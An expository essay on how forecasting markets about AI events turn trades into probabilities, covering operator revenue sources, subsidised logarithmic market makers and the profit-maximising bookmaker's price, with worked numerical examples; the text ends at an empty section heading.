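# Profit-seeking operators of AI forecasting markets and the reliability of their risk estimates

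## How forecasting markets produce a probability and how their operators are paid

In a forecasting market, or prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose value depends on whether an event happens. Readers who never trade treat the price as an estimate of how likely the event is. Researchers at the University of Iowa ran an early one, the Iowa Electronic Markets. Whelan (2026) notes in *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets*, a university lecture on the economics of betting, that the Iowa markets' prices generally predicted elections better than opinion polls did. The Iowa markets capped bets at $500 and charged no fees, because a university funded them as research.

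The large markets of 2026 are businesses. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, licensed the exchange Kalshi in November 2020. Its main rival, Polymarket, settles trades on a blockchain. According to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026), the two now handle billions of dollars a month, and sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume. AI is a small part of this trade. The same analysis counted dozens of AI markets, with $25 million of volume on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. Interest is growing, though. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million, and suggested that such bets may indicate what people who follow AI closely expect.

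The prices also reach people who don't trade. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 6% chance of "the AI bubble" bursting by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) presented the figure to investors as a probability that carried weight because it was backed by real money. Whether a reader should trust such a number depends partly on the traders and partly on the *operator*, the firm or body that runs the market and sets its rules.

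### The $1 contract

A *contract* pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi lists a contract on when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, will achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page in a trading app, showed the contract at 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. The last of these pays if OpenAI announces by December 31, 2029 that it has achieved AGI. *Resolution*, the decision under the written rules on whether the event happened, therefore depends on OpenAI's own announcement.

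Suppose the "before 2030" contract costs 44 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects to get back 50 cents, a gain of 6 cents. Someone who puts it at 30% can buy the opposite contract, "No", for 56 cents and expects to get back 70 cents. Only a person who puts the chance at exactly 44% has no reason to trade. The two sides together supply the dollar that one of them will collect. Polymarket explains in its documentation that a new market has no price until two people make matching offers, such as 60 cents for Yes and 40 cents for No. The system then turns their combined dollar into one Yes contract and one No contract.

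The market price depends on how much each person bets. In Whelan's simplest model, everyone bets the same amount. If the median person thinks Yes has a 50% chance and the price of Yes is 33 cents, more people want Yes than No. The keener buyers then offer more, and the price rises until the two sides balance at 50 cents, which matches the median belief.

Real traders have unequal bankrolls. In a standard model of cautious betting, each trader maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A trader with wealth *w* and belief *b*, facing a price *p*, then buys *w*(*b* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) Yes contracts, where a negative number means No contracts. Purchases of Yes and No must match, which happens only when *p* equals the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs. So a price of 44 cents can come from a trader with $900 who puts the probability at 40% and a trader with $100 who puts it at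 80%. This average is called the *crowd belief*, and it is the simple mean of the traders' beliefs when their wealth is equal.

A market price can differ from what traders believe even when the operator earns nothing. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) gives the general formula for the price at which a trader is indifferent between buying and selling. The formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value to the trader of an extra dollar in that outcome, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a worker sees a 10% chance of losing a job to AI, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to the worker if that happened. The weights are 0.2 and 0.9, so the worker would pay up to 18 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the job is lost. Such buying is insurance, and if it were common, it would raise the prices of contracts on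 AI harms above the probabilities that anyone assigns to those harms.

### Bookmakers, exchanges and automated market makers

A *bookmaker* sets its own prices and takes the other side of every bet. Its built-in advantage is the *margin*, the amount by which the prices of all the outcomes add up to more than $1. Whelan compares prices for one football match, England against Serbia in November 2025, and finds bookmaker margins between 4.7% and 8.5%. The margin was spread unevenly across the outcomes. Bookmakers' odds on England, the favourite, were broadly in line with those on the betting exchange Betfair. On Serbia, the average bookmaker offered 10.25 times the stake, equivalent to 9.8 cents for a $1 contract, while Betfair offered about 13.7 times after commission, or 7.3 cents. If these prices are read as probabilities, the bookmakers' price gives Serbia a chance a third higher than Betfair's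 does.

An *exchange* matches traders with one another and usually earns fees. The trader who posts an offer is the *maker*, and the trader who accepts it is the *taker*. The exchange lists unfilled offers in an *order book*. The *spread* is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books* defines the midpoint as the average of those two prices, and Polymarket displays it as the probability. If the highest offer to buy Yes is 34 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 40 cents, the site shows 37%, although nobody can immediately trade at 37 cents. When the spread exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old.

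An AI example shows how much the choice of number matters. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* divides the possible stock-market values of the AI developer Anthropic into seven ranges. In early November 2026 it showed 65.5% for the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, so the spread was 5.6 cents and its midpoint was 65.5 cents. Buying Yes on all seven ranges cost about $1.115, though only one contract could pay out $1. The excess of more than 11% came from the seven spreads, which the makers who posted the offers stand to earn, rather than from a bookmaker's margin. The seven midpoints added up to roughly 99 cents, so here they were much more sensible estimates than the Yes prices. They were still imprecise for the less likely outcomes. For example, the site showed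 7% for the range from $2.00 to $2.25 trillion when the best offers were 3.2 cents to buy Yes and 11.1 cents to sell it.

A *market maker* continuously offers both to buy and to sell. On an exchange, the market maker is often a trading firm. Kalshi, in a 2024 filing with its regulator, described market makers that must keep quoting prices. The market maker may also be an arm of the operator, in which case the operator is again taking the opposite side of some of its customers' bets.

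The market maker can also be a formula. An automated market maker always quotes a price, raising it when people buy and lowering it when they sell. Chen and Pennock give the example of a policymaker who wants to know the chance of an avian flu outbreak. The sponsor provides a *subsidy*, money it is prepared to lose to traders in return for their information, and caps the loss in advance. The best-known formula of this type is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Because such a market maker is meant to lose money, its operator needs a reason other than trading profit to run it.

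### Where the operator's money comes from

An operator can draw income from five sources, and many combine several:

- Margin: a bookmaker's prices sum to more than $1, and it keeps the difference on average.
- Fees: an exchange takes a cut of trades or of winnings, typically 2% of winnings at Betfair.
- Its own trading: the operator, or a firm it owns, bets on its own market and keeps the gains.
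- Interest on deposits: the operator invests cash that customers leave with it until contracts resolve.
- Sale of data: media companies, trading firms and app makers pay for a feed of prices.

These sources of income give operators different incentives. A bookmaker loses money to customers who know more than it does. An exchange collects its commission whoever wins and, as Whelan points out, has no reason to discourage winners, at least as long as it does not trade against them. An operator that sells data benefits when its prices look authoritative, and one that relies on fees benefits from a high volume of trading on any subject, so both gain from distributing their prices widely. *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports the first partnership between OpenAI and a prediction market, under which ChatGPT displays Kalshi's odds for football matches.

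### Two standards for a price

Calling a price distorted requires saying what it should have been. It could be compared with the crowd belief or with the *pooled estimate*, the best probability obtainable from all the information that the participants hold. Chen and Pennock have the pooled estimate in mind when they write that, in ideal circumstances, a price reflects everything that all the traders know.

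Individual traders' estimates can differ greatly from the probability that their combined information supports. Suppose a laboratory will release a model this year only if the model passes its safety tests, the chips arrive on time and the board agrees. These events are independent, with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 80%. Anna has learned that the model passed and Ben has learned that the chips arrived, but neither knows what the other knows. Each therefore multiplies 0.5 by 0.8 and estimates a 40% chance of release. Someone who knew both facts would estimate 80%.

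A price of 40 cents then matches the crowd's belief exactly but is half the pooled estimate. Neither participant believes the probability is 80 percent, yet 80 cents would be the best available forecast. A bookmaker that had heard both pieces of news and posted 80 cents would have given outside readers a better estimate than one that matched its customers' belief.

Trading sometimes closes the gap. If the price had opened at 20 cents, reflecting the estimate of someone who knows neither fact, Anna would have bought until it reached 40. Ben could have guessed from her buying that she had favourable information he lacked, and bid the price up towards 80. But if the price had opened at 40, neither would have had a reason to trade, and it would have stayed there.

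The crowd belief is the right standard for a sociologist studying what investors think about AI. But a reader who wants to know how likely an AI disaster is should prefer the pooled estimate, and needs the crowd belief only as a step towards it.

### Shift, loss and selection

An operator can make a reader's estimate less reliable in three ways. The first is *shift*, in which the operator moves the price away from what bettors believe. If bettors think an event has a 10% chance and the bookmaker charges 13 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, the price has shifted by three cents. The bettors still hold the 10% estimate, but a reader who treats the price as a probability gets 13%.

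*Loss* occurs when beliefs never reach the price. The people who hold them may face a ban, a low betting limit or a cost that exceeds what they could hope to win. Drew describes companies scrambling to keep employees from betting on confidential information. Such rules keep knowledge out of the price, whatever their merits. Having few traders can have the same effect. Chen and Pennock observe that posting an order in such a market gives away information with little chance of benefit, so informed people stay out, and their absence puts off others. Kalshi's weekly contracts on COVID-19, which began in 2021, averaged about $8,000 each, according to Asterisk. One of them, on whether German cases would pass 35,000 in a week of late December 2021, traded at 3% shortly before Omicron struck, and resolved Yes. This single miss proves little, because events with a 3% chance do happen, but such a small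 market offered hardly any reward for correcting the price.

*Selection* covers the questions an operator never asks and those it asks badly. The AGI contract is badly asked because it pays on an announcement by OpenAI, which could attain AGI and say nothing, or announce it on a generous definition. A price of 44 cents might be an excellent estimate of the chance that the contract pays but a poor estimate of the chance that AGI arrives. Asterisk argues that Kalshi and Polymarket list their AI markets to serve bettors, not to inform anyone, and gives the example of Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?", whose horizon is too short to help with a decision.

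The two standards detect some of these faults better than others. A shift appears as a gap between the price and the crowd's belief. When traders are lost, the price may match the beliefs of those who remain but lie far from the estimate that the missing people could have supplied. When a question is badly asked, the price can meet both standards and still mislead a reader who had a different question in mind.

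### The argument to be tested

The suspicion that profit-seeking operators distort estimates of AI risk can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. An operator that maximises profit posts prices that differ from the crowd belief.
2. The operators of AI markets can act in this way, and do.
3. The effect is large compared with the probabilities at stake.
4. Readers cannot correct for it.

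Therefore the estimates of AI risk that readers take from these markets are distorted.

Premise 1 is supported by a 2024 theorem about a bookmaker that sets its prices to maximize profit. Premise 2 has to extend that result to exchanges, but according to Polymarket's documentation, its prices come from users' trades, not from the company. The argument therefore depends largely on how an exchange can affect prices it does not set.

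Premise 3 depends on the size of the markup relative to the probability. Adding three cents to the 44-cent AGI contract would hardly change anyone's plans, but adding three cents to a contract on a catastrophe to which the crowd assigns 1% would quadruple the apparent risk. Premise 4 depends on what readers can see. A reader who can see all of a bookmaker's prices can divide each by their total to remove the margin, but this recovers the underlying probabilities only if the bookmaker spread its margin in proportion to them, which the bookmakers pricing England against Serbia did not do.

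## Subsidised markets: paying traders for information

A subsidised market is a useful benchmark for commercial ones, because its operator wants the forecast rather than a profit.

A subsidy solves a problem with purely speculative markets, where one person's winnings are another's losses and anyone offered a bet has reason to wonder what the other side knows. Economists have proved "no-trade theorems" under which fully rational speculators would refuse to bet with one another. Chen and Pennock observe that this result doesn't hold when a market maker expects to lose money, because traders as a group can then expect to gain. The market maker can also obtain information from a lone trader by taking the other side of the bet when nobody else is there to do so.

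### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, presented the LMSR as a system of payments for changing a forecast. Programmers usually implement it with a *cost function*, which Li and Vaughan, in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, write as follows. If traders hold q₁ contracts on the first outcome, q₂ on the second and so on up to qₙ, then

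C = b × ln( exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp its inverse. A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price of the next sliver of a contract on outcome i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / ( exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

These prices always add up to $1, so the operator has no margin, and very small purchases and sales have the same price. The operator chooses the number b before trading begins. A larger b gives the market more *liquidity*, meaning that traders must buy more contracts to move the price by a given amount.

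If b = $1,000 and a Yes/No contract opens at 50 cents, a trader who puts the chance of Yes at 60% can raise the price to 60 cents by buying about 405 Yes contracts for $223, an average of 55 cents each. The trader gains $182 if the event happens and loses the $223 if it doesn't, so their expected gain, by their own probabilities, is $20. Stopping at 55 cents would reduce the expected gain to $15, because the trader would miss contracts that cost less than the 60 cents they are worth by their estimate. Going on to 65 cents would also reduce it to about $15, because the trader would pay more than 60 cents for the extra contracts. So a trader who has the money, doesn't mind the risk and plans to trade only once does best by moving the price to their own probability.

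Hanson's payment rule gives the same figures. Whoever changes the prices receives b × ln(new price ÷ old price), calculated from the prices of the outcome that occurs. With b = $1,000, a trader who moves Yes from 50 to 60 cents receives 1,000 × ln(0.6/0.5) = $182 if the answer is Yes and 1,000 × ln(0.4/0.5) = −$223 if it is No. The next trader starts from 60 cents. The intermediate prices cancel in the sum of all traders' payments, so the operator's total loss is b × ln(final price ÷ opening price) for the winning outcome, however many people traded. No price can exceed $1, so an operator who opens n outcomes at equal prices can lose at most b × ln n. With b = $1,000, that is $693 for two outcomes and $1,946 for seven, the number of ranges in Polymarket's contracts on Anthropic's stock-market value.

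### What a correction costs

The expected loss is usually smaller than the maximum. Let the true probability of Yes be π and the opening price r, and suppose that trading brings the price to π. The operator loses b × ln(π/r) if the event happens, which has probability π, and b × ln((1 − π)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. On average, therefore,

expected loss = b × [ π ln(π/r) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − r)) ]

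The quantity in brackets is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the true probability and the opening price. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the factor by which each outcome's price has to change. It is zero if the opening price was right. For small errors it grows with the square of the error, so an opening price twice as far off costs about four times as much to correct.

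Suppose the true probability of some AI accident is 2% and b is $1,000. The operator's loss depends heavily on the opening price.

| Opening price of Yes | Expected loss if traders bring the price to 2% and the market closes | Expected loss if trading continues until the outcome is known | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $595 | $693 | $693 |
| 5% | $12 | $110 | $2,996 |
| 2% | $0 | $98 | $3,912 |

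Most of the $595 in the first row buys nothing of value, because about $583 of it goes to the first person who brings the price down from 50% to 5%, which takes only the general knowledge that such accidents are rare. Hanson points out that patrons minimise their expected payments by opening the market at the probability they believe. An operator who believes 5% and opens there pays only for the refinement of that estimate, but whoever supplies it then has an expected profit of $12.

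That is a poor deal for the trader. To move the price from 5% to 2%, the trader must buy 947 No contracts for $916, with a 98% chance of gaining $31 and a 2% chance of losing the $916. The expected gain is 1.3% of the stake, and the trader may wait years for it.

Per percentage point, the LMSR pays fairly well for correcting small risks, since correcting 50% to 47% would pay only $1.80. But an error in a small risk matters in proportion to the risk, and the reward for a given proportional correction shrinks as the risk does. Moving the price from 0.5% to 0.2%, the same proportional change, pays $1.17.

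If a day of expert work costs $1,000 and moves the price from 5% to 2%, b must be about $82,000 for the expert's expected gain to cover the cost. The operator could then lose up to about $247,000, and the expert would have to stake about $75,000 to move the price that far. An expert with only $10,000 to bet could push the price no lower than 4.4%, for an expected gain of about $280. A subsidy big enough to pay for the research therefore makes the price too hard for one person of ordinary means to correct. The $1,000 expected gain also assumes that the expert can foresee the result. If the research were as likely to end at 8% as at 2%, the expected gain would fall by about a sixth.

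The LMSR formula has no term for how much the event matters, so with the same b it pays as much for refining the odds of a delayed product launch as for those of a catastrophe. An operator who cares more about the catastrophe has to choose a larger b for that market.

If no trader thinks $12 is worth the effort, the price stays at 5%. That price is the *operator belief*, the probability that the operator itself assigned to the event, although it looks like a crowd's estimate. Trading volume is the best clue to which of the two a price reflects.

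Other formulas distribute the subsidy differently across prices. Chen and Pennock compared market makers with the same maximum loss and proved that none can be more liquid than another at every price. Some are more liquid near even odds and others near the extremes. An operator interested mainly in rare disasters could choose one that is more liquid at low prices, and accept that each trade would move the price more if the estimated risk rose to around 50%.

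### Paying less for late news

The third column of the table shows where an operator could save money. When the price opens at 5% and trading continues until the outcome is known, the operator expects to lose $110, of which $98 goes to whoever trades on the result before the price adjusts. Dudík, Frongillo and Vaughan (2014), in *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information*, call this "just-in-time arbitrage". An operator could prevent it by closing the market early, but if the market covers many linked questions, closing it for one result stops trading in all of them.

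Their alternative is a market maker that pays less for information over time. They measure the reward for a belief as the largest expected profit that a trader with that belief could make at current prices. In the example, the LMSR's reward for the correction from 5% to 2% is $12. In one of their designs, the operator knows when a fact will become public but not what it will be. When the fact becomes public, the market maker switches to a new cost function, which in many cases leaves no profit for a trader who knows only that fact. Rewards for other information don't change, nor do existing forecasts on questions that remain open.

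In their other design, the offer shrinks gradually. Their example is a market on whether US unemployment will fall below 5.8% by the end of the year, where a forecast becomes less useful as the government runs out of time to act on it. The price becomes a weaker guide to late news, which might be acceptable in a market meant to give early warning of AI accidents. However, the operator has to know the schedule in advance, and accidents don't follow one as statistical releases do.

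In *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (July 2026), Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu study the more general question of when, and at which prices, a subsidised market maker loses money. The loss comes from *adverse selection*, in which *informed traders*, whose probability estimates are more accurate than the current price, choose when to trade against the market maker. The rate of loss depends on how strongly news moves the probability and on how much money the pricing formula puts at risk at each price. The paper constructs market makers that lose the same percentage of their current value at every price.

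The right formula depends on how the probability moves. If each piece of evidence shifts the odds by a similar factor, the right formula is the constant-product rule used by cryptocurrency exchanges. If the outcome depends on whether a running total, such as a lead in votes, ends above zero, a pool using that rule loses a growing share of its value as the price approaches 0 or 1, so a different formula is needed.

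Moallemi and colleagues also show how to change liquidity over time so that expected losses follow a chosen plan. In one example, the provider is willing to lose a quarter of its capital at a steady rate over the life of the contract. To do this, it has to withdraw liquidity gradually, reaching half the initial level three-quarters of the way through. A front-loaded plan spends more of the subsidy early, when a warning is most useful.

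A market maker that loses the same percentage of its position's value at every price still offers traders little reward for refining a small probability, because the position is worth much less at low prices. With b = $1,000, the LMSR market maker's position is worth $693 when the price is 50% and $98 when it is 2%. Under the formula for the vote-lead case, the value at 2% is about an eighth of its peak. Moallemi and colleagues mention that a designer could favour certain prices, and suggest the region around 50%, where many decisions depend on the probability. A sponsor worried about catastrophes would want to favour prices near zero instead.

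### Market makers that earn some of it back

An operator using the LMSR cannot profit from disagreement between traders, because the LMSR buys and sells at the same price. The operator must also guess the volume of trade in advance to set b, which practitioners regard as a "black art", according to Li and Vaughan. In their example of a two-party election, the price is the same after traders have bought 100 contracts on the Democrat and none on the Republican as after they have bought 10,100 and 10,000, and the next purchase moves it just as much.

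Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) let b grow in proportion to the number of contracts sold. Each purchase moves the price less as trading increases, and the prices of all the outcomes sum to more than $1. If trading ends within certain limits, the market maker makes a profit whatever happens. Suppose b is always 5% of the contracts outstanding, and traders hold 10,000 Yes and 10,000 No contracts. A contract on either side then costs 53.5 cents. The operator has taken in about $10,690 and owes $10,000 whichever outcome occurs.

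The same rule has a larger proportional effect on a small risk. When the balance of trades points to a probability of 2%, Yes costs 2.5 cents and No costs 98.5 cents. The markup adds about a quarter to a chance of 2%, compared with 7% to an even chance. A reader who sees both prices can recover the 2% by taking the midpoint between 2.5 cents and the 1.5 cents implied by the price of No. But anyone who believes the probability is between 1.5% and 2.5% has no reason to trade, so the prices don't show where in that range opinion lies. Li and Vaughan measure the lost information by the size of this set of beliefs. They prove that no market maker in a broad class can both keep increasing liquidity as volume grows and let traders push prices all the way to their beliefs. A designer can earn more by widening the range, but the prices then reveal less about what traders believe.

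A percentage fee has a similar effect at extreme prices. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) proposes a fee on the most a trader could lose, to pay the people who decide whether the event happened. With a 2% fee, even someone certain that an accident won't happen gains nothing by selling Yes below about 2 cents, so the price could not fall far enough to indicate a 1% risk.

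Designers can choose which defect to live with, but they can't avoid all of them. In 2014 Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues, in *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, examined five desirable properties:

- The operator's loss has a limit.
- Traders can't lock in a guaranteed profit.
- Buying something never makes it cheaper.
- Liquidity grows with volume.
- The spread shrinks towards zero as volume grows.

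They proved that no market maker that offers at least two contracts and sets prices from the trading history alone can have all five. The LMSR lacks growing liquidity, and Li and Vaughan's design lacks the shrinking spread. In a later profit-charging design by Othman and Sandholm, buying a contract can lower its price. This may be the worst of the three shortcomings for someone reading the prices, because traders who learn that an outcome is more likely normally raise its price by buying. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) proposes a market maker that blends several cost functions, each suited to a different level of liquidity, and learns how much weight to give each. Its loss stays bounded, and traders can still move the price to match any belief.

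An operator who wants the greatest possible profit gives up more information. *Optimal Automated Market Makers* (Curry, Fan and Parkes, 2024) explains that a market built to elicit information can't have a range of beliefs at which people decline to trade, because it couldn't tell those people apart. A profit-maximising market maker often needs such a range. In one of the paper's examples, the market maker sells one good for 5/6 and buys another for 1/6, with a discount for doing both trades together. If the goods were $1 contracts, those separate prices would keep out anyone whose beliefs lay between 17% and 83%.

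A market maker seeking profit can provide more information than one that breaks even. Das and Magdon-Ismail, in *Adapting to a Market Shock*, simulated a monopolist trading just after an event had changed an asset's value by an unknown amount. When its uncertainty was large compared with the traders', the monopolist offered a narrower spread than a competitive market maker earning zero profit. It accepted losses at first because it learned the new value from the trades, and it used that knowledge to earn more later at a wider spread. This strategy needs enough later trade to recover the early losses. A popular contract on the next model release might attract that much trade, but a contract on a rare catastrophe probably would not.

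### Outside sponsors and non-commercial platforms

A foundation or government could pay the subsidy while a commercial exchange continued to collect fees. The theory for this exists. *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning* (2023) works out general rules for supplying liquidity to markets with any number of outcomes, and *Integrating Market Makers, Limit Orders, and Continuous Trade* combines an automated market maker with an order book.

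A sponsor could imitate the LMSR by posting offers on the exchange. With b = $1,000 and a starting price of 5 cents, it would offer to buy 234 Yes contracts at prices falling from 5 to 4 cents, another 298 between 4 and 3 cents, and 416 between 3 and 2 cents. Someone who believed the risk was 2% could accept all of these offers and expect to gain the same $12. If the exchange charged one cent per contract, its fee would take more than $9 of that. Some of the rest might go to fast professional traders, possibly including the exchange's own trading arm, who spot stale offers without knowing anything about AI.

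A subsidy on an order book also rewards accuracy less directly than one paid through an automated market maker. With a market maker like Hanson's, forecasters who move the price to their own estimate can expect a profit equal to their advantage in accuracy, as Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) note in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, a paper with a co-author from Kalshi's research arm. On an order book, they have to decide how much to bet, and good forecasters often choose badly. On one leaderboard that turned AI systems' forecasts into trades, every system lost money, although several had forecast better than the market. Gu and colleagues devised betting rules that restore the link between accuracy and profit. The simplest is to bet in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. Their guarantee that this works holds only if the market is liquid enough, and a sponsor's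 offers would add liquidity.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has sponsored forecasting platforms outside the commercial exchanges. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes two of them. DAGGRE covered foreign affairs from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and 300 users a month. It paid users $3,000 a month, or about $10 each if that was the total for all users, and none of the money depended on performance. SciCast, which covered science and technology, aimed for ten times as many questions and users and planned not to pay them.

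Combinatorial markets let people bet on one event given another, such as an AI accident given that a licensing law passes. Policymakers often need such conditional estimates, which a single contract on the accident can't provide. Hanson proved that under the LMSR, a conditional bet leaves the estimated chance of the law passing unchanged. He also showed that covering every combination of the basic questions doesn't increase the maximum expected subsidy, although the computation can become unmanageable.

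With play money, the subsidy costs no cash, so the operator can set b as high as it likes and needs funds only for staff, software and writing questions. Hanson cites the Hollywood Stock Exchange, which used automated market makers to support trading in thousands of films and film stars, and notes that play-money markets had done well at forecasting film revenues and scientific progress. Traders in these markets compete for standing or enjoyment, which may be enough to draw an enthusiast to a neglected question but won't persuade a specialist to spend a working day on it.

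A sponsor with $1,000 to spend on one small risk could hire the specialist directly and avoid the $247,000 exposure. The argument for paying through a market is that the sponsor may not know which specialist to hire.

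## The profit-maximising bookmaker: why its price differs from the crowd's belief

An operator that subsidises a market loses money to find out what traders believe. A profit-seeking bookmaker also wants to know what its customers believe, but it has no reason to set its price to match. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (Zhu, Soen and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to describe both operators and concludes that maximising profit and eliciting information are "fundamentally incompatible". Chen and Pennock had already noticed this conflict, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's contribution is to work out where the profit-maximising price lies, which is the main support for the premise that a profit-seeking bookmaker's prices differ from the crowd's belief.

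### The best price without a margin

The model has one bookmaker, many bettors and a question with two answers. The bookmaker puts the probability of Yes at *g*, the operator belief. It sells Yes contracts at a price *a* and, in the simplest version, No contracts at 1 − *a*, so it takes no margin. Each bettor maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, as in the model of cautious betting used to derive the crowd belief. Gamblers call this Kelly betting, after J. L. Kelly, who published the rule in 1956. A bettor whose belief *p* is higher than *a* spends a fraction (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) of their wealth on Yes contracts. For example, someone who puts the chance of an AI accident at 10% and can buy Yes for 5 cents stakes 5.3% of their wealth.

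If a No contract counts as minus one Yes contract, the bookmaker sells a net (m − a) / (a(1 − a)) Yes contracts per dollar of bettors' wealth, where *m* is the crowd belief. It receives *a* for each one and expects to pay out *g*, so its expected profit per dollar of bettors' wealth is

−(a − g)(a − m) / (a(1 − a))

The bookmaker's expected profit is positive only if the price lies between *g* and *m*. At a price of *m*, the bookmaker sells equal numbers of Yes and No contracts and breaks even whatever happens. At a price of *g*, it may sell many contracts but expects no profit on any of them.

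To find the best price in between, it helps to rewrite the profit as

1 − gm/a − (1 − g)(1 − m)/(1 − a)

Its slope is zero when gm/a² = (1 − g)(1 − m)/(1 − a)², which rearranges to

a/(1 − a) = √( g/(1 − g) × m/(1 − m) )

The odds in favour of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. At the price that maximises the operator's profit, the odds are the geometric mean of the operator's odds and the crowd's, which is the square root of their product.

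Suppose the bookmaker puts the risk of an AI accident at 2% and the crowd puts it at 10%. The odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 9. The square root of 49 × 9 is 21, so the bookmaker's most profitable price has odds of 1 to 21, or a probability of 4.5%. A bettor with $1,000 who shares the crowd's view spends $57 on 1,257 Yes contracts. By its own estimate, the bookmaker has a 98% chance of keeping the $57 and a 2% chance of losing $1,200, for an expected gain of $32, or 3.2% of the bettor's wealth. An outside reader sees a risk of 4.5%, which is less than half the crowd's estimate and more than twice the bookmaker's.

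The price is below the crowd's belief when the operator thinks the risk is lower than the crowd does, and above it when the operator thinks the risk is higher. Swapping the two beliefs doesn't change the price, so an operator who believes the risk is 10% and faces a crowd that believes it is 2% would also charge 4.5 cents.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the highest expected profit, as a share of bettors' wealth, is at least the square of the gap between the two beliefs. With beliefs of 46% and 54% and no margin, the profit equals that minimum, 0.64%. The same eight-point gap between 2% and 10% yields five times as much, because contracts on small risks are cheap and a Kelly bettor with a given disagreement buys more of them.

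### Adding a margin

A bookmaker free to set both prices makes even more profit if they add up to more than $1. Anyone whose belief lies between the probabilities implied by the two prices then doesn't bet. If Yes costs 8 cents and No costs 96 cents, a person who puts the risk between 4% and 8% finds both contracts too expensive. This range is the *no-bet interval*.

Zhu and colleagues prove that when every possible belief is held by some bettors, the operator's own belief always lies inside the no-bet interval at the profit-maximising prices. The crowd's belief may lie outside it. A reader can therefore infer roughly what the operator believes from the gap between a monopolist's prices.

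When the bookmaker charges a margin, the price of Yes depends only on the people willing to pay it. The bookmaker's profit on Yes is its gain per contract multiplied by the number of contracts these people buy, and people with more extreme beliefs buy more. Zhu and colleagues show that if two crowds have the same average belief, the bookmaker earns more from the more polarised one. They measure polarisation by second-order stochastic dominance, a standard test of whether one distribution is more spread out than another.

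Suppose the operator still believes the risk is 2% and the crowd's average is still 10%, but 90% of the money belongs to people who agree with the operator and 10% to people who put the risk at 82%. Without a margin, the operator's best price for Yes is still 4.5 cents, because it depends only on the crowd's average belief. With a margin, the operator can ignore the majority and charge the minority 23.4 cents, which raises its expected profit from 3.2% to 7.0% of all bettors' wealth. The price of Yes rises from less than half the crowd's average belief to more than twice that average. If No costs 99 cents, dividing each price by the sum of the two still puts Yes at 19%.

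In the paper's example, the bookmaker puts the chance of Yes at 50%, which is also the bettors' average belief. Half of the bettors hold beliefs spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the other half between 15% and 35%. The bookmaker's profit-maximising prices are 70.7 cents for Yes and 63.4 cents for No. Rescaling them to add up to $1 gives 52.7% and 47.3%, so some of the skew towards Yes remains.

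This example is weaker evidence of distortion than it looks, because a reader who rescaled the prices would miss the crowd's belief by less than three points. The 34% margin is also several times the 4.7% to 8.5% that bookmakers charged on England against Serbia, which suggests that real bookmakers have rivals, or customers who disagree less. The same prices would be compatible with any shared belief from 37% to 70%, since nobody in that range would bet, and this is a more serious loss of information than the distortion.

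### Finding the price from the bets

The bookmaker has to discover what its customers believe, and it can do so from the size of their bets. If a customer buys Yes, the stake as a fraction of wealth reveals the belief:

belief = a + (1 − a) × stake / wealth

At a price of 4.5 cents, a customer with $1,000 who stakes $57 must think the event has a 10% chance of happening. The bookmaker needs to know only its customers' average wealth, which it might estimate from account balances. In the version without a margin, it updates a running average of the inferred beliefs after every bet and puts that average into the geometric-mean formula.

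Zhu and colleagues compared this method with the LMSR in a simulation of 100,000 bettors. They set the operator's belief at 50% and drew the bettors' beliefs from a distribution with an average of about 44%. The price under the LMSR, which is designed to gather information, settled close to the crowd's average. The profit-seeking price settled between that average and 50%. The formula puts it at about 47%, roughly three points above the crowd's average.

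A separate simulation with a margin tested the popular idea that bookmakers adjust prices to attract equal amounts of money on both sides. A bookmaker that did this gave up more than ten times as much profit as one that learned the best prices. However, the learning method could get stuck when beliefs clustered at several levels. With the same customers and the same operator belief, four different opening prices led to four different final prices. The price a reader sees may therefore depend partly on the bookmaker's opening price.

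These results cover questions with two possible answers. *Optimal Online Bookmaking for Any Number of Outcomes* (2025) covers questions with any number of answers, but its bookmaker tries to limit its worst-case loss rather than maximise its expected profit.

### Is profit incompatible with information?

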